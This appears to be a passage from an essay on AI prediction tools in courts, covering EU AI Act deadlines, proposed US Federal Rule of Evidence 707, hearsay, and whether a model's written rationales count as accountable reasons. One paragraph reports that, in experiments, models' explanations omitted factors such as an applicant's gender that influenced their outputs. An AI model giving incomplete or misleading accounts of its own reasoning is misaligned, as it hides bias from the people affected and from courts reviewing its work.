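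The European Parliament and Council exempted high-risk systems already in use or on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If courts count as public authorities here, as seems likely, a court that starts using a prediction tool in mid-2027 could have three years to make it comply.

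### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods reliably applied. This requirement covers any AI tool behind the opinion. The rules leave a gap for witnesses who are not experts. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's point that no rule squarely prevents a police officer, for example, from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

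A prediction would rarely be useful evidence in the case it concerns, because the judge does not need evidence of how she will rule. It could matter in a later case. Suppose Orrin's lawyer had missed the deadline for suing Teska. Orrin might then sue the lawyer for negligence and offer the model's 85% prediction as evidence that Orrin would have won.

Proposed Rule 707, which is not in force, would require "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet the standards of Rule 702. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that one group worried about the rule's effect on evidence that courts admit routinely, such as location data and surveillance footage. In May 2026 the committee decided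 not to recommend action yet and revised the text.

The revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof. Some commentators had suggested unbiased validation tests. Orrin might then argue that outcomes the model forecasts at 85% happen about 85% of the time, even if nobody knows which facts produced this forecast. This could show that the model is generally reliable, but it would not give the lawyer the kind of explanation that CK was entitled to.

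The committee held expert panels on the draft on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the speakers struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was at least three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the wider AI project.

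Furman also explains why the committee doubted that the hearsay rule, which excludes many out-of-court statements, could fill the gap. The usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with an AI process. The title of Bellin's paper nevertheless includes the phrase "hearsay solution". Changing a fact and rerunning the model is probably the nearest substitute for cross-examination.

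### Reasons that somebody answers for

The best legal argument for post-hoc rationales starts from the fact that nobody cross-examines judges about their rulings. A judge has to give reasons that the losing party and a higher court can review, but she does not have to report her mental processes. Even if she made up her mind during the first witness's evidence and found the legal grounds a week later, the appeal judges will generally examine the grounds rather than how she arrived at them. Esposito (2022) therefore argues that the decision needs explaining, not the inside of the machine.

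By this standard, a written rationale at least has the right form. A lawyer could find the gaps in GPT-5.4's answers about the prisoner's printouts, but the model's activations would have been no use to her. Article 86 also fits this view fairly well, since it refers to the main elements of the decision. If the reasons are sound, it may not matter how the model produced them, just as a judgment can be sound even if a clerk drafted it.

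A judge is accountable for the reasons she gives. Suppose she rules for a Georgian builder because nine years is too long to decide a simple wage claim. If an Austrian then brings the same claim, she has to rule for him too or explain the difference. Otherwise his lawyer can quote her earlier judgment against her, and a higher court may overturn the new one.

Writing the same sentence about nine years does not bind a model to use that reason in the next case. If nationality influenced its first prediction, it may well influence the next, and the Austrian could lose for a reason that neither rationale mentions. This worry is realistic because, in experiments, models' explanations have omitted a job applicant's gender or a patient's alertness.

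Human judges can also hide their real motives, sometimes from themselves, which weakens the contrast. But in discrimination cases, courts often ask whether an employer's stated reason for dismissing someone was the real one, and they may compare how the employer treated other people. Changing the builder's nationality and rerunning the model is a similar comparison, but much more controlled than any employer's records allow.

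Esposito's argument is most convincing when a judge checks a rationale and adopts it, because she is then responsible for it. It is less convincing for the insurer's refusal, where no person has adopted the reasons and the GDPR requires an explanation of the principles actually applied. It also does little to help a lawyer decide whether to trust a forecast, since good legal grounds for Orrin's claim do not explain how the model arrived at 85%.

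A concept bottleneck model without leakage would have to treat the two builders alike if their entries matched, so its reasons have some of the force of a judge's reasons.
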